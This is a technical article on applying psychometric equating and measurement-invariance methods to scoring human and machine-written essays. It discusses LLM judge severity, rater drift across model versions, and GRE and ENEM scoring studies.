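# Test Equating and Measurement Invariance for Scoring Human and Machine Text on One Quality Scale

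## What it means to score human and machine text on the same scale

Test equating and measurement invariance come from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational testing. Equating converts scores on one version of a test into scores on another, so that it doesn't matter which version a candidate took. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to what it measures in the same way in every group that takes it. Psychometricians developed both for people taking exams, but the same problems now arise in scoring writing. Human raters, LLM judges (language models instructed to score or compare texts) and reward models (models trained on preference data to give texts numerical scores) all score human and machine text on the same scales, and people use the scores to decide which is better. Here, "evaluator" means anything that scores a text, and "source" means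 whoever or whatever wrote it.

Suppose an LLM judge scores two sets of essays out of 5. The essays by people average 3.4 and those by a language model average 4.2. The machine essays may be better, and psychometricians call this kind of real difference impact. The two sets may instead be equally good, with the judge giving machine essays extra points, say because it rewards phrasing that language models share. This is called source-dependent scoring. The rubric may also measure different things in the two sets, which is easier to miss. Tidy organisation in a student's essay is a decent sign that the student has thought the argument through. A language model may produce tidy organisation whatever the state of the argument, so a 4 for organisation would carry different information about its essay.

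The 0.8-point gap looks the same in all three cases, and more than one cause can contribute to it. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter on exam data, lists almost the same causes of a gap between groups of students: a true difference in ability, items that measure something unintended, and irrelevant causes such as the conditions in which people sat the test. Only the last two are bias. Dorans and Holland (1992), working at ETS, the American testing organisation, made this distinction in *DIF Detection and Description* by separating impact from differential item functioning (DIF), a gap on a single item that remains between people of matched ability.

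The closest real case to the two piles comes from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 essays each. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that any were machine-written, scored the essays from 0 to 6. So did e-rater, the exam's automated scoring engine, which uses features such as grammar errors, word length and the number of discourse units rather than an LLM judge. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 with the human raters and 5.32 with e-rater. E-rater's average was higher than the human raters' for all ten models, by 0.30 points for Gemini and by 2.22 for the original Llama.

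ETS built e-rater on human essays, and its scores for those essays agree well with human raters' scores. Zhong and colleagues think its features are good enough for human writing but fail on machine essays, which have nearly faultless language and shallow content. If so, the third explanation applies here. However, this takes the human raters as the standard, and they could have their own biases when scoring machine prose.

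### When scores are comparable

Quality, the property that the score should measure, is a latent variable: nobody observes it, and a statistical model infers it from the scores. With that in hand, the condition for a fair comparison fits on one line:

P(score | quality, source) = P(score | quality)

The vertical bar means "given". Among texts of equal quality, knowing who wrote one should not change its chance of getting a 2, a 3 or any other score. This is William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, with "source" in place of his population groups. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) point out in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* that the definition applies to a single item as well as to a whole test.

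The condition requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average. An evaluator might give texts of a certain quality 3.5 on average whether a human or a machine wrote them, but score the machine texts less consistently. A larger share of the machine texts would then clear a pass mark of 4, even though their quality and expected score are the same as those of the human texts.

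Almost no evaluator will meet this condition if it is taken literally. Borsboom (2006) notes in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* that invariance holds only when the difference between groups is exactly zero, and that a large enough sample will probably expose bias in any item. In practice, the importance of a bias depends on its size relative to the gap under study. If the gap is 0.8 points, a bias of 0.05 does little harm to the conclusion, but a bias of 0.6 would account for most of the gap.

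Average scores cannot show whether the condition holds. If the machine essays are half a point worse than the human essays and the judge adds half a point to each machine essay, both groups average the same even though the scoring is badly biased. An unbiased judge will give the groups different averages whenever they differ in quality. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make this argument about personality questionnaires given to language models in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Human averages on such questionnaires lie near the middle of the scale. A model that picks the same answer every time also lands there, because its answers to opposite statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" cancel in the total. They conclude that similar totals are "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence of a shared trait.

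Item biases can cancel out in real tests as well. Borsboom discusses five analyses of the English and Spanish versions of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for cognitive impairment. All five found bias in the same four items, three of them easier for English speakers and one easier for Spanish speakers. These biases averaged out across the whole test, leaving the total score virtually unbiased. The same could happen with an essay rubric if machine text were scored too high on "grammar" and too low on "originality". The total score could then be used to compare human and machine text, but the scores on separate criteria could not.

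### From exam candidates to texts

To use the testing literature on judged text, one has to translate its vocabulary.

| In testing | In judged text |
|---|---|
| Examinee | Text |
| Ability | Quality |
| Test item | Rubric criterion, or the evaluator |
| Demographic group | Source |

When a rubric yields only one overall score, evaluators can take the place of test items, so five judges scoring the same essay are like a five-item test. Most research that applies psychometrics to language models instead treats the model as the examinee. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Large language model psychometrics*. When text is being scored, a model can be the writer, the evaluator, or both.

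Test equating carries over imperfectly to machine text, partly because two hundred essays from one model come from a single set of weights and a couple of prompts, whereas two hundred students each bring a different education. Zhong and colleagues found that machine essays on the same prompt were generally more alike in wording than human essays were, and that essays from models such as GPT-4 were also more alike in meaning. The number of essays therefore overstates the amount of evidence about machine writing.

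Rubrics also have few items, and many methods for finding a biased item depend on having plenty of others to compare it with. The mathematics test in Briggs's chapter has 31 items, while the rubric for essays in ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, has five competencies. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that a judge's scores on the five competencies were more correlated than the essays explained, a pattern psychometricians call halo. Asking for each competency in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation from .31 to .16. A judge that fills in the whole rubric at once may therefore give less than five items' worth of information.

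The quality of machine text varies widely from model to model. In the GRE data, human raters' average scores ranged from 1.82 for Llama to 4.78 for Gemini, a wider range than most gaps between people and machines that anyone would want to explain. Developers also replace their models every few months, so "machine text" changes while psychometricians study it, unlike a roughly stable group such as "native speakers of Spanish".

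Sühr and colleagues' deeper objection to using human tests on language models is that what a test measures in people may not exist in a model. This is a serious problem for personality inventories but less so for essays, because a claim can lack support and a paragraph can stray from its topic whoever wrote it. However, people wrote the rubrics with human failings in mind, so the rubrics may not cover the ways machine text goes wrong.

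### Quality, logits and the Rasch model

The simplest model that connects quality to scores takes one criterion that a text either meets or fails. If the chance of meeting it is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 27% is −1. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, sets the logit equal to a difference:

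ln(p / (1 − p)) = quality − difficulty

Texts and criteria thus lie on a single scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places online comments, survey items and raters on one scale of hatefulness, measured in logits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the same extension of the model, with terms for influences such as a rater's severity, which is a general tendency to score low. It also lists recent uses of this extension on LLM judges.

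Suppose the criterion "supports its claims with evidence" has a difficulty of 0.5. A human essay of quality 1.5 is 1 logit above that and has a 73% chance of passing. If the judge is lenient with machine text on this criterion, so that its difficulty there is −0.3, a machine essay of the same quality has an 86% chance of passing. A machine essay of quality 0.7 has a 73% chance, so it looks as good as the human essay even though it is worse.

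This small example shows the main difficulty of the subject, because the model uses only the difference between quality and difficulty. Raising the quality of every machine text by 0.8 gives exactly the same predicted scores as making every criterion 0.8 easier for machine text. If only one of many criteria favours machine text, it will stand out. If they all favour it equally, no analysis of the scores alone can separate bias from impact, as Briggs warns about exams, and something from outside the rubric has to fix the scale.

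Raw points are misleading near the top of a scale because the same improvement in quality, measured in logits, adds fewer points to a text that already does well. Going from 0 to 1 logit raises the pass rate by 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 raises it by only 7.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the latent variable. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that models of this kind are coherent only if the latent variable is real. If "quality" were just a summary of an evaluator's scores, "texts of equal quality" would have no meaning independent of those scores, and nobody could ask whether the evaluator had scored such texts fairly. Wu and colleagues caution that a latent variable is a product of the statistical model, while the construct, here good writing as people understand it, belongs to a theory. Scores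 can pass every test of invariance because they measure the same thing equally well in human and machine text, even if that thing is not good writing.

### Why correlation with human scores does not settle the matter

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by correlating its scores with human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that did this with medical experts and reports a median correlation of .69. A correlation shows how well the judge preserves the experts' ordering, but it cannot reveal a constant offset. Its formula subtracts each evaluator's average, so adding 20 points to every score the judge gives would not change the correlation.

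Sunkavalli shows that judges can correlate about equally well with human scores yet differ widely in the scores they give. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM on its scale of 0 to 1000, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, with correlations of .50 and .53 respectively. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the offset next to the correlation, which ought to be standard practice. Its two judges correlated positively but weakly with human ratings and scored 23.0 and 9.5 points too high.

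An offset that applies equally to every text doesn't affect a comparison between sources, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. An offset that applies to only one source biases the comparison, and correlation with human scores is a poor guide to either kind of offset. Suppose human scores are exactly right, half the texts come from each source, and machine texts are 1 point better on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point within each source. A judge whose only fault is random error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, correlates with the human scores at .75. If the judge also adds an undeserved half point to every machine text, the correlation rises to .77, because the bonus widens the existing gap between the sources.

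Something similar may have happened in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which studies program code reconstructed by a decompiler and then tidied up by a language model. The LLM judge ranked the versions much as a human rater did (rank correlation .77), but the gap between its scores for raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the human rater's. Nearly all of the disagreement was in the scores for the raw code. One human rater and 20 pairs are not enough to determine whether the judge or the rater was inaccurate.

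A more direct check is to compute the gap between judge and human scores separately for each source. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this for work people produced with help from two model families. The judge scored GPT-assisted work 0.33 points higher than the human raters did, and Claude-assisted work 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not significant (p = .07), but that is weak grounds for assuming it is zero. The check also works only if the human raters treated both families alike.

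A judge with a large bias between human and machine text can still be useful for comparing texts from the same source. Borsboom gives the example of a Mini-Mental State Examination item that asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version is easier to say, so the item is unfair when comparing speakers of different languages, but it can still rank Spanish speakers properly. The item "What state are we in?" is a bigger problem because the answer probably depends on schooling, which also varies within each group. Similarly, a judge that gives all machine text the same bonus can still pick the best of ten machine drafts, but that ranking is suspect if the bonus is actually for polish, which varies from draft to draft.

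Psychometric methods therefore separate questions that a single correlation combines. Linking and equating address whether two evaluators can share a scale. Rater models and DIF analysis test whether one evaluator treats two sources alike, and broader tests of measurement invariance examine whether the rubric as a whole measures the same thing in both. A good result on one question does not settle the others. For example, Sunkavalli's twelve judges all scored student essays, so aligning every judge with the human scale would not show how any of them would score a machine-written essay.

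## Equating: putting two evaluators' scores on one scale

Two LLM judges can agree about which essays are good and still give the same essay 450 and 600 out of 1000. Comparing their scores requires a rule that converts one judge's scores to the other's scale. Psychometricians call any such rule a link and reserve "equating" for the strictest kind, which makes the two sets of scores interchangeable for every purpose. Equating was developed for exams, which testing programmes keep reissuing in new versions, called forms, so that candidates can't learn the questions in advance. The teaching module *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) explains that test writers cannot make two forms exactly alike in difficulty. Equating corrects for this unintended difference. When judges score text, equating usually has to correct for differences in how severe the judges are.

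Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, separates equating from weaker kinds of link. A concordance matches scores on tests with similar uses but different content, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two large American college admissions tests. The match depends on who sat them. In one concordance, mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score, and the conversion came out differently for men and women. Prediction gives up on matching the scales and makes the best guess at one score from the other:

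predicted y = mean_Y + r × (sd_Y / sd_X) × (x − mean_X)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and sd is the standard deviation. If r is .5 and judge X scores an essay one standard deviation above average, the essay's predicted score from judge Y is only half a standard deviation above average. Using that predicted score to predict judge X's score gives a quarter of a standard deviation above average, instead of the original one standard deviation.

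The correlation also determines how well a converted score predicts the other evaluator's score. Two sets of random numbers can be aligned perfectly, but the converted numbers will not predict anything. Moses repeats the advice that two tests should correlate at .866 or more before anyone publishes a concordance, because at .866 knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. The median correlation of .69 between LLM judges and medical experts is well short of this. At .5, roughly what Sunkavalli's judges achieved on the ENEM essays, a judge's score reduces the uncertainty about the human score by only 13%.

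### What equating requires

Moses lists six requirements for equating, which real tests meet only approximately. Both evaluators must measure the same construct. If one judge rewards argument and another rewards grammar, no formula will make their scores interchangeable, even if their averages match. The evaluators must also work under the same conditions, which for an LLM judge include the rubric. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall score on the ENEM essays instead of five, some judges' severity changed by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores.

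The conversion must be symmetrical, so that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score. Prediction is not symmetrical, as the example above shows. The conversion must also be population invariant, meaning that any group of texts would give the same conversion. Researchers can test whether human essays and machine essays do.

Both evaluators must be highly and equally reliable. Reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from stable differences between texts rather than from random error. The last requirement, equity, is that a writer should have no reason to prefer one evaluator to the other. This requirement has caused the most argument.

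### Lord's argument

Frederic Lord, an ETS psychometrician, gave equity an exact definition in 1980. A text's true score is the average it would get from an evaluator over endless repeated scorings. Equity holds if, for every true score t and every possible score s,

P(converted X score ≤ s | t) = P(Y score ≤ s | t)

This resembles the condition for measurement invariance, but it compares two evaluators rather than two sources of text. *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (Brennan, 2010) summarises Lord's conclusion that equating is either impossible or unnecessary. Evaluators who make random errors can satisfy the equation only if they are so alike that their scores need no conversion.

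Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a text deserves 55. A perfectly consistent evaluator will always fail it and an erratic one will sometimes pass it, so its writer should prefer the erratic one. The writer of a text that deserves 65 should prefer the consistent one, which will always pass it. No formula applied to the scores can remove this difference between the evaluators. Shrinking the erratic evaluator's scores towards the average would reduce the random variation, but it would also reduce the differences between good and bad texts.

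Practitioners answer by asking for less. First-order equity requires only that texts with the same true score get the same average score from both evaluators after conversion. Second-order equity adds that the scores should vary equally around that average. Brennan works out when the usual linear conversion meets these weaker conditions. It multiplies scores by sd_Y / sd_X, but the right multiplier is the ratio of the standard deviations of the true scores. The two ratios differ by a factor of

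√(reliability of X) / √(reliability of Y)

If judge X has a reliability of .64 and a human panel has .81, the factor is .8/.9, or .89. A real gap of 10 points between two groups of texts, measured on the panel's scale, would shrink to 8.9 points. With equal reliabilities, the factor is 1 and first-order equity holds exactly. Second-order equity also requires the random error to be about the same size for good and bad texts. Curved conversions generally meet neither condition exactly, though they tend to come closer as reliability rises.

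Van der Linden (2019), in *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, disputes the conclusion. He found a wrong statistical assumption in Lord's proof, though the theorem still holds because test scores are discrete. If the problem is relaxed slightly, the opposite is true, and any two forms that measure the same ability can be equated, whatever their reliability or length. In earlier work he had proposed a separate conversion for each level of ability. Moses sides with the critics of that scheme because two candidates with the same raw score could get different converted scores. For texts, the scheme would also require a good estimate of a text's quality before its score could be converted, and the score was supposed to provide that estimate.

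### Collecting the data

*Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (Kolen, 2025) gives the example of a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with a different form used each year. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the form got easier or the candidates got better. Every equating design holds either form difficulty or candidate ability constant.

In the single-group design, both evaluators score the same texts. In exams, candidates may tire or learn from the first form, so programmes often have half of them take the forms in reverse order. LLM judges aren't subject to fatigue, and in separate calls they have no memory of the previous text, so this is the natural design for comparing them. It also provides the correlation between their scores.

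In the equivalent-groups design, each evaluator scores a different random half of the texts. This suits human raters who have time to read each text only once, but it needs more data than having both evaluators score the same texts. If the two evaluators' scores correlate at .5 and have the same spread, the equivalent-groups design needs twice as many scorings to estimate the difference in severity with the same precision.

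The common-anchor design links two non-equivalent collections of texts through a shared set of anchors. For example, an old judge scores last year's essays, a new judge scores this year's, and both score the same anchor essays. One can then convert the new judge's scores to the anchor scale, and from there to the old judge's scale. This works only if the anchors resemble the texts they represent. For exams, Moses gives the traditional minimum anchor length as 20 items or 20% of the test.

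The anchor scores also have to be collected before the old judge becomes unavailable. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored the Portuguese essays but not yet the English ones. After that, only its stored scores could be used to link it to another judge.

### Converting a score

Suppose judges X and Y score the same 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows how many essays received each score from each judge.

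| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 10 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3.10 | 1.30 |
| Judge Y | 0 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 4.20 | 1.03 |

The task is to convert a 5 from judge X to judge Y's scale. Mean equating adds the difference between the averages, 1.1 points, and arrives at 6.1, which is above the top of the scale. It ignores the fact that judge Y uses a narrower range of scores. Linear equating allows for this by matching the standard deviations as well:

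y = mean_Y + (sd_Y / sd_X) × (x − mean_X) = 4.20 + (1.03 / 1.30) × (5 − 3.10) = 5.7

Equipercentile equating converts a score on X's scale to the score on Y's scale with the same percentile rank. Judge X gave 85 of 100 essays less than 5 and 10 essays exactly 5. By convention, half of those 10 count as below 5, so a 5 has a percentile rank of 90. Judge Y gave 90 essays a 5 or less and the other 10 a 6. The 90th percentile on Y's scale is therefore the boundary between 5 and 6, so a 5 from Judge X converts to 5.5.

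The linear method assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape and differ only in centre and spread. That assumption fails here, because judge X's scores have a long tail at the top and judge Y's have one at the bottom. The equipercentile method allows for different shapes, but at the extremes it relies on a handful of essays, so practitioners usually smooth the distributions first. When the shapes are similar, the two methods give nearly the same results, and the linear one is simpler.

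Item response theory (IRT), the family of models to which the Rasch model belongs, does the conversion on the logit scale instead. Each time someone fits such a model to a new set of scores, the scale gets its own zero point and, in most IRT models, its own unit. Two linking constants, A and B, bring the scales together:

quality on Y's scale = A × quality on X's scale + B

One common method sets the multiplier A to the ratio of the standard deviations of the anchors' estimates in the two analyses, then chooses the constant B so that their averages match. With A fixed at 1, as in the Rasch model, only the averages matter. If the anchor essays average 0.2 logits in the analysis of judge X's scores and 0.9 in that of judge Y's, adding 0.7 to every estimate from X puts it on Y's scale. Fitting a single model to all the scores at once also puts the estimates on one scale, without a separate step.

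### Aligning evaluators, not sources

All these formulas give an answer whatever numbers one puts into them. Suppose somebody equates the scores of the machine essays (X), which averaged 4.2, to those of the human essays (Y), which averaged 3.4. Every machine essay loses 0.8 points and the gap disappears. This would happen even if the machine essays really were better, so the procedure removes the evidence of any real difference in average quality.

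Matching two evaluators' averages makes sense when both evaluators scored the same texts, or when the texts were randomly divided between them. Here it is a mistake, because the essays were not randomly assigned to human and machine writers, so there's no reason to expect the two sets to be equally good. Kolen describes a similar practice in testing, where the scores from each test date are rescaled so that their distributions have the same characteristics. If a testing programme gives every year the same average, its scores can't show whether candidates have improved.

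Equating is the right tool for two judges, two versions of a judge, or a judge and a human panel. The analyst works out one conversion between the evaluators' scores and applies it to every text, whoever wrote it. With the linear conversion in the example above, a gap of 0.8 points between the sources on judge X's scale becomes 0.63 on judge Y's, because Y spreads scores out less. The conversion changes the units of the gap but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't remove bias either. If judge X gives each machine essay an undeserved half point, the essays keep the full half point after mean equating to another judge's scale.

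Matching distributions within each source is appropriate only for ranking texts against others from the same source. Someone who wants the top tenth of the human essays and the top tenth of the machine essays can use percentile ranks within each set, but those ranks can't show which set is better.

### Re-scoring old papers

Exams with written answers already had the problem that arises when an LLM judge changes, because their raters change from year to year. If this year's raters are stricter, this year's candidates look worse. Testing programmes deal with this by trend scoring, in which the current raters re-score a sample of old papers. The papers haven't changed, so a properly measured change in their scores must come from the scoring.

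*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) examines a licensing test for new educators. The programme had reused two old forms of the test. For each form, the researchers mixed about 500 old papers in with the new ones for the current raters to score. On average, the current raters scored the old papers 0.84 points lower than before on one form and 0.72 points higher on the other, out of about 114. Without the re-scoring, the equating error was 0.91 points on one form and 0.75 on the other. The programme considers an error of more than half a point large.

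Using only the multiple-choice questions as the anchor, which would avoid the need for raters, left errors of 0.73 to 0.93. Having one rater instead of two re-score each old answer kept the error between 0.27 and 0.41, so re-scoring was worthwhile even with one rater. Pass or fail decisions agreed at least 97% of the time under every method, so few candidates would have noticed a difference. Liao and colleagues warn, however, that small shifts in the same direction can add up over a chain of equatings. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008) had found that a re-scored anchor gave about the same equating error as the equivalent-groups design.

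The choice of which old papers to re-score can make raters' strictness appear to change when it hasn't. If a programme re-scores only papers that originally got top marks, some of those marks were lucky, and those papers will tend to score lower the second time even if the raters are just as strict. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the usual paired t-test can indicate stricter raters, more lenient raters or no change, depending only on how many papers the programme picked at each original score. They propose comparing papers with the same original score instead. Among papers that first got a 4, for example, the scores that second raters gave at the time are compared with the scores that current raters give.

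They note that the same issues arise when comparing an automated scoring engine with its revised version. For an LLM judge, the remedy would be to score the anchor texts twice with the old version while it is still available, then once with the new version.

Drift among human raters can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. A large pool of raters changes gradually, a few people at a time, and some of the changes cancel out. Upgrading an LLM judge, by contrast, can shift all its scores in the same direction at once.

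### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, measured the size of these shifts. It covers the ENEM essays and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 scoring competition, 2,377 in all. Eleven of the twelve judges scored both sets, and every judge scored each of its essays three times. On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge's scores averaged 219 points higher than the most severe judge's on the 1,000-point scale, even though the two judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores.

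Five pairs of judges each consisted of an older and a newer model from the same provider. In every pair, the two models differed in severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

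The shifts go both ways, even within the Sonnet family, so the shift from one upgrade doesn't predict the shift from the next. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 0.74 standard deviations with no change in their writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

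Sunkavalli then tried to convert each judge's scores to the human scale, using 100 human-scored essays as anchors and 400 others to test the result, over 200 random splits. Without any conversion, the root mean square error against the human scores averaged 191 points across the judges. Adding a constant offset reduced it to 160, linear equating to 154 and equipercentile equating to 178. Ten anchor essays were enough to get most of the offset's benefit, reducing the error to 167.

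Sunkavalli blames the poor equipercentile result on overfitting, meaning that the conversion fit chance features of the 100 anchor essays. A likelier cause is the judges' low correlation with the human scores, which averages .515. If 133 points is 0.74 of a standard deviation, the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180. Matching the judge's mean and spread to the human ones should then leave an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)), or 177 points, almost exactly the equipercentile figure. The prediction formula should leave 180 × √(1 − .515²), or 154 points, the same as the figure for "linear equating", so that method was probably prediction rather than equating.

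Prediction achieves its low error by pulling scores towards the average, which also shrinks gaps between groups and so affects comparisons between sources. If machine essays averaged one standard deviation above human essays on a judge's scale, the prediction formula would put them only about half a standard deviation above on the human scale. None of the conversions is much use for a single essay. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points.

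The remaining error has several sources. Stable disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in their scores, and variation between repeated calls accounted for 7.8%. Repeating calls to the same judge removes only the variation between calls. The human scores are also imperfect, since they come from practice websites that published one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed with Nova Lite. The offset cut this to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

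A constant offset also works only if a judge is equally strict with good and bad essays. On two of the four English essay sets, all eleven judges became harsher, relative to the human raters, as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If machine essays are better than most human ones, a judge that is harsher on better essays would score them lower than human raters would because of their quality alone, which could look like bias against machines. The audit cannot test for this because students wrote all 2,377 essays.

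## Whether a conversion made on human text holds for machine text

Suppose an analyst has used student essays to estimate a conversion from an LLM judge's scores to a human panel's scale, and now wants to apply it to essays written by a language model. Equating theory requires population invariance, which means the conversion must be the same in every group. The analyst can test this by having the panel score some machine essays too, estimating the conversion again from those alone, and comparing the two results. The test is worthwhile because, according to Moses, some of the most serious problems with equating in practice arise when a testing programme estimates a conversion in one group and applies it to another.

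In this invented example, a constant offset is enough to convert the judge's scores:

| | Judge's average | Panel's average | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 3.4 | 3.2 | subtract 0.2 |
| Machine essays | 4.2 | 3.5 | subtract 0.7 |

A judge score of 4 converts to 3.8 for a human essay and 3.3 for a machine essay. If the analyst subtracts 0.2 from every judge score, the gap between human and machine essays stays at 0.8 points, but the gap in the panel's scores is 0.3.

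### An index of invariance

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced the usual measure of such differences, the root mean square difference (RMSD). For a judge's score x, it is

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_g × [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / sd_Y

Here g is a group of texts that share a source. The conversion estimated from that group alone turns x into e_g(x), and the conversion estimated from all the texts turns x into e(x). The weight w_g is the group's share of the texts, and Σ sums over the groups. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. Dividing by sd_Y, the standard deviation of the panel's scores, expresses the result in standard deviations. A companion index, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all the judge's scores before taking the root, which gives one number for the whole scale.

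If half the essays in the example come from each source, the overall offset is 0.45, and a 4 converts to 3.55. Each source's own conversion differs from the overall one by 0.25 points, so with a standard deviation of 1 point, the RMSD is 0.25. If only a tenth of the essays are machine-written, the overall conversion moves close to the human one and the RMSD drops to 0.15, although the two sources' conversions still differ by half a point.

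Moses notes that Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan suggested subtracting one group's conversion directly from the other's. This difference is probably the better number to report for human and machine text, because it doesn't depend on the share of machine essays in the dataset, which is usually just the researcher's choice.

Dorans and Holland also worked out a simple case in which the groups' conversions are straight lines with the same slope. The index then depends only on standardized mean differences, which are the gaps between group averages divided by the standard deviation. Two sources share a conversion if the standardized gap between them is the same on the judge's scores as on the panel's. In the example the gaps are 0.8 and 0.3, so the conversions differ by 0.5 standard deviations. This method needs only averages and standard deviations, but its results will be misleading if the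 judge is harsher on good essays from one source than from the other.

### How small is negligible

Testing programmes usually ignore a difference of less than half a reported score unit because rounding would mostly hide it. Von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, applied this rule to a 40-item licensing exam with a standard deviation of 7.17 points, which made the threshold 0.5/7.17, or 0.07 standard deviations. When they compared conversions for men and women, the RMSD never rose above 0.05 and the REMSD was 0.01.

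However, the estimates were noisy. Even with nearly 10,800 candidates, the 95% confidence interval for the RMSD extended beyond 0.07 at most scores. In samples of 500, the standard error of the REMSD was at least 0.10, which is above the threshold. Each candidate took only one form, whereas having both evaluators score every text would give more precise results. But a small comparison that finds no significant difference is still weak evidence of invariance. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* covers a stricter approach, which requires data that rule out a difference large enough to matter.

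The half-unit rule can also fail near a pass mark. Puhan, Larkin and Rupp (2006), in *Subpopulation Invariance of Equating Functions*, point out that 150.4 and 150.6 differ by much less than half a point but round to 150 and 151. They studied a certification test for Spanish teachers. On one form, Hispanic candidates averaged 98 out of 113 and the others 79, and the Hispanic group's conversion differed noticeably from the overall one. A second form with more candidates showed a smaller difference, so part of the first result may have been chance. Machine text poses a similar problem, since all the essays from a model may be much better or worse than the human essays used to make the conversion.

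The rule is too lenient for comparing sources anyway. On a six-point scale with whole-number scores, half a unit is 0.5 points, so the invented example would pass with an RMSD of 0.25, even though using the wrong conversion makes a 0.3-point gap look like 0.8. Rounding may hide a small shift in one essay's score, but not in the average of several hundred essays. A sensible limit would be a small fraction of the gap being studied.

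### Ten models and the GRE

The closest thing to a real test is the GRE study by Zhong and colleagues, in which expert raters and the e-rater engine both scored 2,000 machine essays. Because e-rater agrees well with human raters on human essays, a conversion between their scores made on human text should change the scores very little. The study's 2024 figures don't include matching averages for human essays, so the human-text side of the comparison relies on e-rater's general record.

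| Model | Raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama (original) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

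A single correction for machine text would not work for all ten models. The average difference between e-rater and the human raters is 0.77 points, and subtracting it from every e-rater score would leave Gemini 0.47 points below the raters' average and the original Llama 1.45 above. The original Llama is the main outlier. Without it, the average difference is 0.61, and the other nine models all lie within about 0.3 points of that.

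Even among those nine, one correction would not settle which model writes better, because subtracting the same amount from two models' scores can't change their order. The raters scored Gemini 0.11 points above GPT-4o, while e-rater scored GPT-4o 0.24 points above Gemini. Chance might explain the raters' difference, but e-rater's is too large for that.

For some models, e-rater also barely distinguished one essay from another. It gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while the raters split them almost evenly between 4 and 5. An offset can correct the average score but can't separate essays that e-rater scored the same. The data also don't show how to convert an e-rater score of 3 for GPT-4o, because e-rater gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6.

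All the essays answered one of two GRE prompts, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the differences could be larger or smaller for current models. The journal version, *AI-Generated Essays* (2026), again finds that existing scoring systems are inadequate for machine text, and it recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking and reweighting the existing ones. ETS's other recent work on machine essays, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), is about detection rather than scoring.

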